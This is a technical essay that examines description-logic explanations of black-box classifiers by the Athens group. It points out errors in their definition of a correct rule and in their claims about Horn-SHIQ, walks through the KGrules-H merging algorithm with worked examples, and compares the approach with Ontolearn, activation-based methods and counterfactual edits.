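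The same construction works for CLEVR-Hans3 and Visual Genome, whose TBoxes consist of simple inclusions, whenever at least one exemplar lies outside the positive set. Dervakos and colleagues write that a standard description-logic reasoner can check whether a rule is correct, but a reasoner applying their definition would reject the rules they present as correct.

Entailment requires the classifier to output the class for every exemplar that could meet the conditions, given what S leaves open, but the test in Theorem 1 covers only exemplars that provably meet them. To close this gap, an expert would have to record what the patients do not have. For the rule about a sore throat and a lung finding, it would be enough to assert that p1 has no lung finding and that p2 has no sore throat. With those assertions in the ABox, neither patient can meet the conditions in any model, so S⁺ entails the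 rule. But the assertion about p1 would be false if he has the cough heard in his recording.

The error remained through peer review. In the first round of reviews in 2022, an anonymous reviewer of the paper by Liartis and colleagues wrote that the theorem "seems to be correct" but complained that its proof was missing. The group then added the proof from the earlier paper. Reviewers did not mention the error in their April and May 2023 reviews, and the journal version repeats the definition, the theorem and the proof.

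### Repairing the definition

The simplest repair is to turn the theorem into a definition, so that a rule is correct if all its certain answers lie in the positive set. The group's algorithms already work with certain answers, so this leaves the algorithms' results unchanged, and it makes the closing axiom unnecessary. The 2021 workshop paper in effect took this approach, since its under-explanations are queries whose certain answers are all positive. The problem arose only when the 2022 paper added a definition based on entailment.

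Another repair still defines a correct rule as one that holds, but requires it to hold in only one model, the universal model of a consistent Horn knowledge base, which Liartis and colleagues call the canonical model. In this model, p1's only finding is s1, a sore throat, and the exemplars that meet a rule's conditions are exactly the rule's certain answers. If MedicalAdvice contains exactly p3, p4 and p5, the rule holds in this model exactly when its certain answers lie in the positive set. This repair is less general because it works only for knowledge bases that have a universal model.

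Work on explanations outside the Athens group also defines guarantees directly over data. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) starts by defining an explanation as a minimal set of an input's feature values such that every possible input with those values gets the same class. Checking this for a black box can require exponentially many tests, so the paper also defines a version that has to hold only for the instances in a sample. Checking that version takes time proportional to the number of instances times the number of features. The paper describes this as adding an artificial constraint that no other inputs exist, much like the closing axiom. The constraint is enough there because each instance has a known value for every feature. Listing the exemplars is not enough because an exemplar's description can be incomplete.

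*Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (2024) defines a rule as coherent with a classifier if every data point that meets the rule's conditions gets the class in its conclusion. The paper proves that, given complete data about the classifier's outputs, a set of rules is coherent exactly when it is consistent with those data. This suggests a similar test that a reasoner could run on explanation datasets if S is consistent and Horn. When the rule is added to S with the classifier's positive results and its negative ones, such as ¬MedicalAdvice(p1), the result is consistent exactly when the rule's certain answers lie in the positive set.

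The rule about a sore throat and a lung finding passes this test because the canonical model satisfies everything at once. The rule about a sore throat alone fails because it would place patient p1, who provably has a sore throat, in MedicalAdvice, which contradicts the classifier's output. This test checks only whether the data contradict the rule. The published definition is too demanding because it requires the rule to follow from the data.

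### What a correct rule guarantees

Under the repaired definition, a correct rule for a class guarantees that the classifier puts an exemplar's feature data in that class whenever the knowledge base implies that the exemplar meets the rule's conditions. For the cough rule, the guarantee covers two recordings, p4's and p5's. It does not cover recordings without exemplars, even those from patients who have a cough, or the exemplars p1, p2 and p3, whose coughs nobody entered. The journal paper uses the term Cynthia Rudin prefers for such explanations in a 2019 article, "summary of predictions". The term fits the guarantee well because a rule summarises outputs the classifier has already given.

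The guarantee can also fail as the annotations improve. Suppose the experts annotate a cough for every patient whose recording contains one. The cough rule then returns all five patients, and its precision falls from 1 to 3/5. The rule about a sore throat and a lung finding gains p1 as an exception, and its precision falls to 3/4. Both drops occur even though the classifier and the recordings have not changed. If S⁺ had entailed a rule, new assertions could not have undone it, because entailment is monotonic. The published definition would have provided this stability, but it requires far more information about what patients do not have. Under the repaired definition, "has a cough" in a rule therefore means "provably has a cough, given these annotations and axioms".

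A rule can also be correct without giving any information about the classifier's behaviour. No patient has a finding that is provably both a dry cough and a loose cough, so a rule with that condition has no certain answers. The empty set is a subset of every positive set, so the rule is correct whether its conclusion is MedicalAdvice or NoMedicalAdvice. The journal paper sets the precision of such a rule to 0, although elsewhere it equates correctness with a precision of 1. The workshop paper avoids the problem by requiring an explanation to have at least one positive answer.

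Dervakos and colleagues overlook this case in their own illustration, the rule that sends pictures of wild animals to the class *zoo*. They write that the rule would not be correct for the picture of the wolf if the TBox lacked the axiom Wolf ⊑ WildAnimal. But without the axiom the query has no certain answers, so the rule is correct by Theorem 1, though its recall falls to 0. Any claim that a rule is correct should therefore include its recall, or simply the number of certain answers.

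### Rules with exceptions

Requiring every rule to be correct can exclude useful ones. The sore-throat rule covers the whole positive set with a single condition, but one patient, p1, makes it incorrect. The journal paper therefore also accepts rules with exceptions. A rule is correct with exceptions EX, where EX is a set of exemplars, if it becomes correct once the assertion Exemplar(a) is removed for every a in EX. The sore-throat rule is correct with exceptions {p1}, because the query no longer returns p1 once Exemplar(p1) is removed.

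Under the original definition of correctness, this would work only if p1 were also removed from the closing axiom. Deleting an assertion can't by itself make a rule follow, because a smaller knowledge base never has more consequences. Using certain answers avoids this problem, since removing Exemplar(p1) removes an answer. The definition also doesn't require EX to be as small as possible. Every rule is correct with exceptions if EX contains all the exemplars, so in practice one should list only the certain answers outside the positive set.

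Patient p1 is an exception because the classifier treated him differently from the other patients with recorded sore throats. Whether he should have seen a doctor is a medical question that doesn't affect this status, so an exception is not necessarily a mistake by the classifier.

Penaloza also objected to this part of the method in his first review of Liartis and colleagues. In his view, the exceptions are usually the cases that most need explaining, because they are the difficult ones. The method only identifies them as exceptions, and they could conceal important details such as bias.

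The group responded by expanding its discussion of exceptions in the published version. It agrees that users should look at the exceptions, and expects this to help them find biases and study how the model behaves on outliers. It concedes that this could be a lot of work and leaves a systematic method to future research. The group defends allowing exceptions mainly because they make simpler rules possible. For class 3 of CLEVR-Hans3, the best correct rule involved five objects and had a recall of only 0.42. The best rule with exceptions had a precision of 0.99 and was exactly the description that defines the class, a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere. The group argues that a user would probably learn more from this rule and its few exceptions than from the correct rule.

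That is a good reason to show rules with exceptions, but it doesn't answer Penaloza's question of why the classifier treats the exceptions differently. The cough example has no correct rule covering the exceptions that could answer it, because every query that returns p1 or p2 also returns p3. Any rule for NoMedicalAdvice that covers either patient therefore has an exception of its own, and the highest precision such a rule reaches is 1/2, for patients with dyspnoea.

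Comparing rules can suggest why the classifier treated p1 as it did. Adding a lung finding to the conditions of the sore-throat rule excludes p1 and keeps the other three patients, so the missing lung finding is one possible explanation. But p1 may have unhealthy lungs even though no lung finding was recorded, so a doctor would have to examine him or listen to his recording again before relying on this explanation.

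## Computing the rules

The Athens group wrote the rules for the five patients by hand, which is manageable with five exemplars and one role. For larger datasets, it developed two algorithms. KGrules, which Dervakos and colleagues published in 2022, generates every tree-shaped query up to a chosen depth and compares their answers. KGrules-H, from *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, starts with a complete description of each exemplar in the positive set and merges these descriptions into increasingly general queries. KGrules-H can't use axioms, so they have to be applied to the ABox first.

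### Applying the axioms to the ABox

Materialisation adds every assertion that the axioms imply. For simple inclusions, a program goes through the ABox, adds whatever each axiom implies about the assertions already there, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. For the findings of p3 and p4, this takes three passes:

| Finding | Recorded as | First pass adds | Second pass adds | Third pass adds |
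|---|---|---|---|---|
| s3 (patient p3) | SoreThroat | Finding | | |
| s4 (patient p3) | Dyspnoea | LungFinding | Finding | |
| s5 (patient p4) | SoreThroat | Finding | | |
| s6 (patient p4) | DryCough | Cough | LungFinding | Finding |

For all five patients, the ABox grows from 21 assertions to 35. A program can then answer any query without the TBox, by matching the query against the assertions.

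Many individuals in a large ABox have the same recorded properties, so a reasoner can handle them as a group. In *Ontology Materialization by Abstraction Refinement in Horn SHOIF*, Glimm, Kazakov and Tran (2017) group individuals that have the same concepts and roles, reason about representatives of each group, and copy the conclusions back to the original individuals. They repeat this until nothing new follows. The eight findings in the cough example form four such groups, one for each recorded symptom.

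### Endless chains

Materialisation can go on forever if an axiom implies that unnamed things exist. Suppose the ABox contains Person(ann), and the TBox states that every person has a parent who is a person:

Person ⊑ ∃hasParent.Person

The program creates a name n₁ for Ann's parent and adds hasParent(ann, n₁) and Person(n₁). Because n₁ is a person, it also needs a parent n₂, who needs a parent n₃, and so on.

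No program could avoid this. Suppose a finite ABox without axioms gave the same answers about Ann as the original knowledge base for every conjunctive query.

1. Ann has ancestors in every generation, so the ABox must contain a chain of hasParent links of any length starting from her.
2. If the ABox has k individuals, a chain of k links must visit one of them twice, so it contains a loop.
3. A query for people whose line of ancestors runs into such a loop therefore returns Ann.
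4. The original knowledge base has a model in which Ann's ancestors form an endless line without loops. Ann is therefore not a certain answer to this query, which contradicts the assumption.

*The Data Complexity of Description Logic Ontologies* (Lutz and Wolter, 2016) uses an endless chain of this kind to show that whether a finite materialisation exists depends on the type of query. For conjunctive queries in general, every materialisation is infinite. For tree-shaped queries whose roles all point away from x, one extra individual n is enough, with the assertions hasParent(ann, n), Person(n) and hasParent(n, n). Such queries can check for a parent, a grandparent or a more distant ancestor, but they can't detect that n is its own parent.

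### What holds for Horn-SHIQ

Horn-SHIQ is a fairly expressive description logic that allows inverse and transitive roles and some counting, but restricts "or" to keep query answering tractable as the data grows. In the 2021 workshop paper, Liartis and colleagues state that every Horn-SHIQ knowledge base has a finite canonical model. According to the journal paper, materialisation is possible for Horn-SHIQ, but a finite materialisation may not exist even for simpler logics such as DL-Lite.

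A canonical model in Horn-SHIQ need not be finite, so the claim about finite canonical models is false. The axiom about parents shows this using only "has some", which Horn-SHIQ and the much simpler logic EL both allow. *First Order-Rewritability and Containment of Conjunctive Queries in Horn Description Logics* (2020) constructs the canonical model for another Horn logic as a set of assertions, and notes that the set can contain additional individuals and can be infinite.

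The journal paper's claim about materialisation probably comes from a second meaning of the word. Glimm and colleagues, whom the journal paper cites on this point, define materialisation as adding all implied assertions about individuals that already have names. The result is always finite because there are only finitely many names to combine. For Horn-SHIQ, Datalog, a language of if-then rules, can compute these assertions. Carral and Krötzsch (2020) list several translations into Datalog that preserve these assertions, although the resulting rule set can be exponentially large.

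In Ann's case, this kind of materialisation adds nothing, since the data already contains Person(ann), the only implied assertion about a named individual. A query for persons correctly returns Ann, but a query for people with a parent returns nobody, although Ann is a certain answer. So the finite materialisation is reliable for queries whose variables only need to match named individuals, but it can miss answers that depend on unnamed ones. Glimm and colleagues describe materialisation in such logics as a stepping stone towards answering queries by rewriting them.

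Query rewriting allows a given rule to be evaluated over a Horn-SHIQ knowledge base without a finite canonical model, and *Query Rewriting for Horn-SHIQ Plus Rules*, by Eiter, Ortiz and colleagues, gives an algorithm for conjunctive queries. Rewriting doesn't help KGrules-H, however, because KGrules-H requires a finite description of everything known about an exemplar. Ann has no such description, because any query that mentions n generations of her ancestors can be extended to n + 1.

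KGrules-H is safe to use when no axiom implies unnamed things, as in OWL 2 RL, a restricted version of OWL that supports rule-based reasoning, or when the chains of unnamed things end. For example, if a patient has cystic fibrosis, the program can invent names for the pancreas and the genetic origin and then stop. The condition Exemplar(x) keeps these invented names out of the answers. The error about Horn-SHIQ does not affect the published experiments, whose TBoxes contain only simple inclusions or are empty, but it would matter to someone who relied on the claim when choosing a richer medical ontology.

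### Most specific queries

Once the ABox is materialised, KGrules-H converts each positive exemplar's description into a query. It takes everything connected to the exemplar by a chain of roles, in either direction, and replaces the exemplar's name with x and every other name with its own variable. For p3 and p4 this gives:

- p3: {Exemplar(x), hasFinding(x, y₁), SoreThroat(y₁), Finding(y₁), hasFinding(x, y₂), Dyspnoea(y₂), LungFinding(y₂), Finding(y₂)}
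- p4: {Exemplar(x), hasFinding(x, z₁), SoreThroat(z₁), Finding(z₁), hasFinding(x, z₂), DryCough(z₂), Cough(z₂), LungFinding(z₂), Finding(z₂)}

These are the patients' most specific queries, a term we define using subsumption. A query q′ subsumes a query q if replacing variables other than x in q′ can turn all its conditions into conditions of q. Every answer to q is then also an answer to q′. For example, the query for a patient with a lung finding subsumes p3's query, because its variable can be replaced with y₂. A most specific query for an exemplar returns the exemplar and is subsumed by every other query that returns it.

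The conversion produces the most specific query for p3 because any query that returns p3 must match the part of the ABox connected to p3. The converted query is a copy of that part, so it returns as few other individuals as possible. The queries for p3 and p4 return only p3 and p4 respectively. The most specific query for p1 also returns p3, p4 and p5, because they have sore throats too.

The size of a most specific query depends on how the ABox connects its individuals. Suppose the annotators also recorded that all five patients attended the same hospital. The hospital would then connect all the patients, so each most specific query would have 14 variables, one for each of the five patients, the eight findings and the hospital. The description of p4 would include the fact that his hospital also treated someone with dyspnoea, which doesn't help explain the classifier's output for p4.

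### Merging p3 and p4

Merging two queries should produce the most specific query that returns the answers to both. The journal paper calls this the query least common subsumer. It subsumes both queries, and every other query that subsumes both also subsumes it.

KGrules-H computes it by treating each query as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow for each role condition, and taking the Kronecker product of the two graphs:

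- The product has a node for every pair of variables, one from each query.
- The label of a pair consists of the concepts that both variables have.
- An arrow links two pairs if both original queries have a corresponding arrow with the same role.

The queries for p3 and p4 have three variables each, so the product has nine nodes. The pair (x, x) becomes the new answer variable and has the label Exemplar. It has arrows to the four pairs of findings. The other four nodes pair a patient with a finding and have no arrows, so the algorithm drops them. The labels of the four pairs of findings are:

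| | p4's sore throat | p4's dry cough |
|---|---|---|
| **p3's sore throat** | SoreThroat, Finding | Finding |
| **p3's dyspnoea** | Finding | LungFinding, Finding |

The merged query therefore asks for a patient with a sore throat, a lung finding and two findings of any type. The last two conditions are redundant, because the sore throat already satisfies both. Removing them leaves

{Exemplar(x), hasFinding(x, y), SoreThroat(y), Finding(y), hasFinding(x, z), LungFinding(z), Finding(z)},

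which is the query for a sore throat and a lung finding. It returns p3 and p4, and also p5, whose loose cough is a lung finding. The algorithm keeps the two Finding conditions because it no longer has the axioms that make them redundant, but someone presenting the rule to a doctor could leave them out.

Without the axioms, the ABox contains only the recorded symptoms. The pair of sore throats has the label SoreThroat, and the other three pairs have no label, because dyspnoea and a dry cough have no recorded concept in common. Once the redundant pairs are removed, the merged query requires only a sore throat. It returns p1 as well as p3, p4 and p5, so p1 becomes an exception. This is the most specific query that covers p3 and p4 without the axioms, so no other algorithm could find a query that covers both patients and excludes p1.

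### Choosing which queries to merge

The journal paper merges p3 and p4 to illustrate the product, but a full run on the positive set would begin with p4 and p5, because KGrules-H merges the two least dissimilar queries at each step, using a rough measure. For each variable in one query, it finds the variable in the other query that lacks the fewest of the first variable's concepts and arrows, and counts the missing ones. It does this in both directions and adds up the counts.

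For p3 and p4, the dyspnoea variable lacks a match for Dyspnoea, and the dry-cough variable lacks matches for DryCough and Cough, so the dissimilarity is 3. It is also 3 for p3 and p5. For p4 and p5 only DryCough and LooseCough have no match, so it is 2. The run therefore has two steps:

1. Merging p4 and p5 gives "a sore throat and a cough", which returns p4 and p5.
2. Merging the result with p3 gives "a sore throat and a lung finding", which returns p3, p4 and p5.

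Without the axioms, all three dissimilarities are 2, so the measure does not determine which pair to merge first. The axioms therefore affect both which queries the algorithm merges and which terms remain after merging.

With n positive exemplars, KGrules-H makes n − 1 merges and outputs the query each merge produces. Earlier queries tend to have higher precision and later ones higher recall. The group then uses a database with reasoning support to compute the queries' certain answers and scores, and lets the user choose among the queries.

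### What merging guarantees

If the algorithm uses the full product, the last query has the fewest exceptions of any query with a recall of 1, and it is exact if an exact query exists. Any query that returns the whole positive set must subsume each exemplar's most specific query, and therefore also the last merged query, so it must return every exemplar that the last query returns. The order of the merges doesn't affect this result.

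The guarantee does not extend to correct rules that cover only part of the positive set, although one sentence in the journal paper suggests that it does. Suppose a classifier labels three mushrooms as edible and one as poisonous:

| Mushroom | Odour | Cap | Stem | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | almond | brown | smooth | edible |
| m2 | almond | white | scaly | edible |
| m3 | none | brown | smooth | edible |
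| m4 | foul | brown | smooth | poisonous |

Since m1 and m3 differ only in odour, KGrules-H merges them first and obtains the query "a brown cap and a smooth stem", which has m4 as an exception. This query has nothing in common with m2, so merging the two gives a query that returns all four mushrooms. The algorithm never produces the rule "if the odour is almond, the class is edible", which has no exceptions and covers two of the three edible mushrooms.

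This happens because KGrules-H doesn't use the exemplars outside the positive set until it has finished merging. It therefore doesn't have to compute certain answers, which can be very slow, during the search. But the search can't avoid exceptions or identify which shared conditions are useful. If all five patients were recorded as adults, for example, the rule for MedicalAdvice would include being an adult as a condition, even though this excludes nobody.

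### Removing redundant conditions

Condensation, which removes every redundant part of a query, is coNP-complete, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. KGrules-H approximates it by comparing pairs of variables. It deletes a variable v if another variable w has all of v's concepts and all of v's arrows to and from the same variables. Merging v into w would then add no conditions to the query, so deleting v doesn't change the answers. This takes on the order of k⁴ steps for a query with k variables.

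This procedure finds all the redundancy in the queries about coughs, where every finding is linked directly to the patient. It can miss redundancy in longer chains. For example, a merged query might ask for a patient with

- a sore throat y that affects an inflamed body part t, and
- some finding z that affects something u.

The second line is redundant because y and t already satisfy it. But the procedure can't delete only z, since y has no arrow to u, or only u, since z has no arrow to t. Removing the line requires matching z with y and u with t at the same time.

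### How merged queries grow

Some merged queries are large even without redundant conditions. For example, one picture in the style of CLEVR-Hans3 might show a large red rubber cube and a small blue rubber sphere, and another a large blue metal cylinder and a small red metal cube. The product of their descriptions requires something large, something small, something blue and a red cube. None of these conditions makes another redundant, so merging two descriptions with two objects each gives a query with four.

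If each of n most specific queries has at most m variables, the last product can have on the order of mⁿ variables and take m²ⁿ steps to compute. The positive set for class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3 has 125 pictures. If each picture showed five solids, multiplying their 125 queries without removing anything would produce 5¹²⁵ (about 10⁸⁷) object variables.

Removing redundant variables after each merge prevents this for CLEVR-Hans3. Its pictures have only one level of objects, and only 324 full or partial combinations of properties are possible. If two object variables have the same combination, one is redundant, so the reduced query has at most 324 object variables. The group could therefore use the full product in that experiment. This limit does not apply when objects have relations to one another.

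The journal paper offers two remedies. One is KGrules-HT, a version of the algorithm that discards any merged query that still has more than t variables after the redundant ones are removed. Its running time is polynomial, on the order of n³ + n²t² + nt⁴. Discarding a merged query also loses the two queries that went into it, so the exemplars they described play no part in later merges. With a limit of four variables, merging the two pictures above gives a query with five, one for the picture and four for the objects, so the algorithm discards it and returns nothing. The group recommends finding a suitable limit by experiment.

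The other remedy, greedy matching, replaces the product. It pairs each variable in one query with at most one variable in the other and keeps only the conditions that both queries share under this pairing. It starts with the two answer variables, then repeatedly adds the pair that contributes the most shared conditions while keeping the query connected. The result has no more variables than the smaller query. For queries with a and b variables, one merge takes on the order of a²b² steps, or slightly more with simpler data structures.

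For p3 and p4, greedy matching pairs the sore throats with each other and the dyspnoea with the dry cough, which gives the same seven conditions that remain in the product once the redundant ones are removed. For the two pictures, it pairs the cubes first because they share both a colour and a shape, and then pairs the sphere with the cylinder. The result requires a red cube and something blue but loses the conditions "something large" and "something small", so it also returns a picture of only a small red cube and a small blue sphere.

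| Method | Size of the merged query | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full product | up to mⁿ variables | nothing in the last query, but the computation may be infeasible |
| Product with a size limit | at most t variables | the guarantee for the last query, and any exemplars whose merged query is too large |
| Greedy matching | no more variables than the smaller query | the guarantee for the last query, because some shared conditions are lost |

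The pairing that shares the most conditions is hard to find, and the greedy procedure doesn't always find it. With either remedy, the order of the merges can affect the last query as well as the earlier ones.

### Exhaustive search in KGrules

The 2022 algorithm, KGrules, constructs all tree-shaped queries up to a maximum depth and computes the certain answers of each, rather than starting from the positive exemplars. If several queries have the same answers, it combines them into one that contains all their conditions. It then arranges the resulting queries in a graph in which each query leads to others with fewer answers, so a user can search it for a query whose answers match the positive set.

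Dervakos and colleagues prove that every correct tree-shaped rule within the depth limit has a counterpart in this graph that has the same scores and is at least as specific. KGrules would therefore find the rule about almond odour that KGrules-H misses. But KGrules can't express conditions that form a loop, such as two findings that affect the same body part. KGrules-H uses a product that can preserve such a loop when the descriptions share it.

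Its main problem is the number of queries. With v variables, there are on the order of 2^(v·|CN|) · 4^((v−1)·|RN|) tree-shaped queries, where |CN| and |RN| are the numbers of concept names and role names. This is because each variable can have any combination of concepts, and each role can link two connected variables forwards, backwards, both ways or not at all. With three variables, the seven clinical concepts and one role of the cough example give about 34 million queries.

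Most of these queries have no answers. If the ABox is materialised, KGrules can build queries one condition at a time and stop extending a query once it has no answers. The version used in the group's experiments simplified the search further by skipping condensation, keeping one arbitrary query for each set of answers and ignoring queries with few answers. According to the paper, such shortcuts may affect the algorithm's theoretical properties.

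KGrules also has an advantage when materialisation is impossible, because the variant the group implemented, for DL-Lite, rewrites queries instead of materialising the ABox. DL-Lite can express the axiom about parents, but the depth limit keeps the search finite by fixing how many generations a query can cover. The group lists algorithms for such logics as future work for KGrules-H.

### Why the group did not use an existing algorithm

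Finding a query from its answers is an established problem called query reverse engineering. Before the journal accepted the paper on KGrules-H, a reviewer asked how the new algorithm differed from existing ones for knowledge bases, whether it was more efficient, and why the group hadn't adapted one of those.

According to the published paper's introduction, recent work on knowledge bases concentrates on whether a solution exists and how hard it is to compute. Among the practical alternatives, one set of algorithms finds only tree-shaped queries, and another finds solutions that amount to one large disjunction of the positive examples. For the five patients, such a solution might be "a sore throat and dyspnoea, or a sore throat and a dry cough, or a sore throat and a loose cough", which is accurate but lists the cases without showing what they have in common.

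Algorithms for ordinary databases have other limitations. Many expect a user to keep labelling examples during the search, and some rely on database keys. Several also exclude self-joins, so a query can't use the same table twice. This would rule out "a sore throat and a lung finding", which uses hasFinding twice.

These are good reasons to reject algorithms whose output would make a poor explanation, but they do not settle the question about efficiency. The paper compares KGrules-H with KGrules and two rule extractors for tables, but not with any other algorithm for learning queries over knowledge bases. The objection to tree-shaped queries also matters little for the mushrooms and the coloured solids, whose descriptions are all trees. It matters more for photographs and handwritten digits, whose objects can be related to one another.

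### Class-expression learners

Class-expression learning is another way to search for a description. According to Demir, Baci and colleagues (2025), in *Ontolearn*, the task is to find a description-logic concept that has the positive examples as instances and excludes the negative ones. Given p3, p4 and p5 as positive examples and p1 and p2 as negative ones, a learner could return

∃hasFinding.SoreThroat ⊓ ∃hasFinding.LungFinding,

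which is the same explanation as before in a different notation.

DL-Learner was the established tool for this task, but its developers have not actively maintained it since its last release in 2021. The current alternative is Ontolearn, an open-source Python library that reimplements two of DL-Learner's algorithms and adds nine newer ones, some of which use neural networks. It can find the instances of a concept with standard OWL reasoners or, when the knowledge base is too large for memory, by translating the concept into a query for a graph database. It can also use a language model to put the learned concept into ordinary sentences. Other researchers have used Ontolearn to explain graph neural networks.

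CELOE, one of the algorithms that Ontolearn took from DL-Learner, starts with ⊤, the class of all things, and makes it more specific step by step. It checks candidates against both positive and negative examples, so it can favour a condition such as almond odour that excludes the poisonous mushroom. It can also find short descriptions early because it doesn't need to start with everything known about each exemplar. However, its search is heuristic and lacks the guarantee that the full product gives for the last query.

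Class expressions can also use "or", "not" and "only", which the Athens rules lack. A learner could describe a handwritten 1 as an image that contains only long vertical lines. An OWL reasoner would not return the image for this description, because under the open-world assumption the image might contain other lines that were not recorded. A graph database can instead treat unrecorded lines as absent. It would then return the 1 and exclude a 4 with additional lines, but it would also treat anything an annotator left out as absent from the image.

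## Other ways of connecting a classifier to an ontology

Four years before the Athens group's first paper, researchers used a class-expression learner to explain image classes in an ontology's terms. Others have since linked ontologies to database records and to the neurons inside a network, and the Athens group has found a second use for its explanation datasets. What each design links to the ontology largely determines what readers can conclude from its explanations.

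| What the ontology describes | What the method needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| objects in each input | annotated inputs and the class of each | a concept that covers one class |
| images that activate a neuron | annotated images and access to the network | a label for the neuron |
| records in a database | mappings from tables to ontology terms, and the class of each record | a query in the ontology's terms |
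| concepts detected in a network's activations | access to the network and labelled examples of each concept | a derivation of the network's output |
| pairs of inputs from different classes | an explanation dataset | edits that turn one description into the other |

### From annotated images to hidden neurons

Sarker and colleagues used images from ADE20K, a collection of 20,000 photographs labelled with the type of scene and the objects in it. Their first test used three outdoor warehouses as positive examples and three indoor warehouses as negative examples. They built an ABox like the one for CLEVR-Hans3, but took the objects' classes from SUMO, a general-purpose ontology of about 25,000 terms, and then ran DL-Learner on the two groups.

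DL-Learner returned ten solutions. Some use the annotators' words, such as ∃contains.Road, while others use a more general SUMO term that no annotator had entered, such as ∃contains.Transitway. Two solutions include the condition that a picture contains no floor or no ceiling. Neither condition follows under the open-world assumption, so the search must have treated unrecorded objects as absent.

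The oddest solution is ∃contains.SelfConnectedObject. A self-connected object is anything that doesn't consist of disconnected parts, so both roads and shelves qualify, and two of the indoor pictures contain shelves. Presumably the concept separates the two groups only because the knowledge base did not classify the indoor objects as self-connected.

In a later test, the concept ∃contains.SentientAgent covered all eight pictures of markets and none of the twelve pictures of warehouses and workrooms. It would also have covered one warehouse picture, which shows a man driving a forklift, if the annotations had included him.

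None of these concepts describes a neural network, because the scene labels came with the dataset. Sarker and colleagues assumed that a trained network had assigned them. If a real network's outputs replaced the labels, the concepts could support about as strong a claim about that network as an Athens rule does.

The 2017 paper proposed applying the same idea to hidden neurons, the units between a network's input and output. Abhilekha Dalal, Pascal Hitzler and colleagues later did so for an image classifier. For each neuron, the positive examples are images that activate it strongly, and the negative examples are images that activate it weakly or not at all. A concept learner produces a label, such as "building", and the researchers test the label by checking whether new images of buildings activate the neuron more than other images do.

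The label could have failed the test on new images, so it does more than summarize the original examples. The test supports a claim about one neuron's responses, but it doesn't measure how much that neuron contributes to the classifier's output. It also requires access to the network's activations, which people outside the company that runs the classifier may not have.

### Database records

In *Ontology-based explanation of classifiers* (2020), Croce, Cima, Lenzerini and Catarci start from a database whose records a classifier has sorted into two classes. Their approach comes from ontology-based data management, in which an organisation keeps its existing tables and writes mappings to an ontology. Each mapping pairs a query over the tables with a statement in the ontology's terms.

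Suppose a clinic stores visits in a table with one column for the patient and one for a code, where code 17 means a dry cough. A mapping could state that the patient in any row with code 17 has a finding that is a dry cough. If p4's row contains this code, the mapping and the TBox together imply that p4 has a lung finding, without anyone writing an ABox by hand.

An explanation is again a query whose certain answers should match the records in one class. The method scores candidate queries on several criteria, such as how many records of the class a query returns, how many others it returns and how long it is. Unlike KGrules-H, it describes each record using only data within a chosen number of links, so p4's description can include his hospital without including every other patient treated there.

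Mappings reduce the work of annotation, since a new record gets a description as soon as it enters the database. If the classifier reads the same columns that the mappings use, the description is computed from the classifier's own input. This links the description to the input more closely than an expert's notes about a recording would, but the classifier may still ignore the columns that the explanation mentions. For audio and images, mappings can only translate what someone has already recorded about each file.

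### Concepts in a network's activations

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), connect the ontology to the classifier's internal state. For each concept of interest, they train a small "mapping network" that takes the activations of neurons in the classifier as input and outputs whether the concept applies to the item the classifier is processing. Training it requires examples labeled for that concept.

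In the cough example, one mapping network might detect a sore throat and another a dry cough from the activations that p4's recording produces. Their outputs become assertions about p4. If the ontology also contains an axiom that anyone with a sore throat and a lung finding should seek medical advice, a reasoner can derive the classifier's output and present the derivation as a justification. This method needs such an axiom to get from the detected concepts to the class, but the Athens definition forbids it.

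The method can explain a new recording without expert annotation, the requirement Penaloza originally criticized in explanation datasets. If a mapping network works well on new examples, the activations contain information about its concept, but that information may have no effect on the classifier's output. If the cough classifier's activations encoded sore throats but its output didn't depend on them, the mapping networks and the derivation would be the same. Testing for this dependence would require changing the part of the activations that encodes the concept and checking whether the output changes.

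### Counterfactuals from an explanation dataset

The Athens group uses its explanation datasets to compute counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the classifier to assign another class. In *Choose your Data Wisely*, a counterfactual for an exemplar a and a class C consists of an exemplar c whose feature data the classifier puts in C, and a set of edits that turns a's description into c's. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a concept or a role. The algorithm searches for the c that requires the least editing.

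*Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (Filandrianos et al., 2022) uses the TBox to measure the size of each concept edit. It treats the TBox as a graph in which each inclusion is an edge and the most general concepts are linked to ⊤. The size of a replacement is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two concepts. If cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals, then replacing Cat with Dog has size 2 and replacing Cat with Ant has size 4. The size of an insertion or deletion is the concept's distance from ⊤, which is 1 for Animal and 3 for Cat, so adding or removing a specific concept counts as a larger edit than adding or removing a more general one.

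The same calculation works for the two patients whom the cough classifier does not send to a doctor. It counts only changes to the findings, not the hasFinding links from the patients.

| From | To | Edits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | p3 | insert dyspnoea | 3 |
| p1 | p4 | insert a dry cough | 4 |
| p1 | p5 | insert a loose cough | 4 |
| p2 | p3 | insert a sore throat | 2 |
| p2 | p4 | replace dyspnoea with a dry cough, insert a sore throat | 5 |
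| p2 | p5 | replace dyspnoea with a loose cough, insert a sore throat | 5 |

The explanation is therefore that p1 would have needed dyspnoea and p2 would have needed a sore throat. Both lead to p3.

These costs depend on how the axioms are written as well as on what they imply. For example, adding DryCough ⊑ Finding to the TBox changes no query answers, because the other axioms already imply it. But it creates a shortcut in the graph that reduces the cost of inserting a dry cough from 4 to 2. The lowest-cost counterfactual for p1 then becomes p4, and the explanation changes from "if he had dyspnoea" to "if he had a dry cough". A medical ontology with many intermediate levels in one branch and few in another can distort the costs in the same way.

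*Choose your Data Wisely* acknowledges that path length may not be the best measure of similarity and lets users set the weight of each edit. For example, they can give replacing Old with Young an infinite weight, since nobody can act on advice to become younger. The 2022 version also favours small edits that come with a large change in the classifier's confidence score, and it can chain several exemplars together. One of its explanations gets from "bedroom" to "computer room" in two steps, first by adding a person and then by adding two more people and two more laptops.

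### What the edits can claim

The target of each counterfactual is a real item that the classifier puts in the other class. The group guarantees that its explanations are valid and feasible in this sense, but the guarantee does not cover the original item after the edit. In an example from *Choose your Data Wisely*, the classifier labels an animal in a forest as wild and an animal in a bedroom as domestic. The explanation is to replace the forest with a bedroom, but the paper acknowledges that the classifier's label for the first picture with a bedroom in it is unknown, because the method can't edit pixels.

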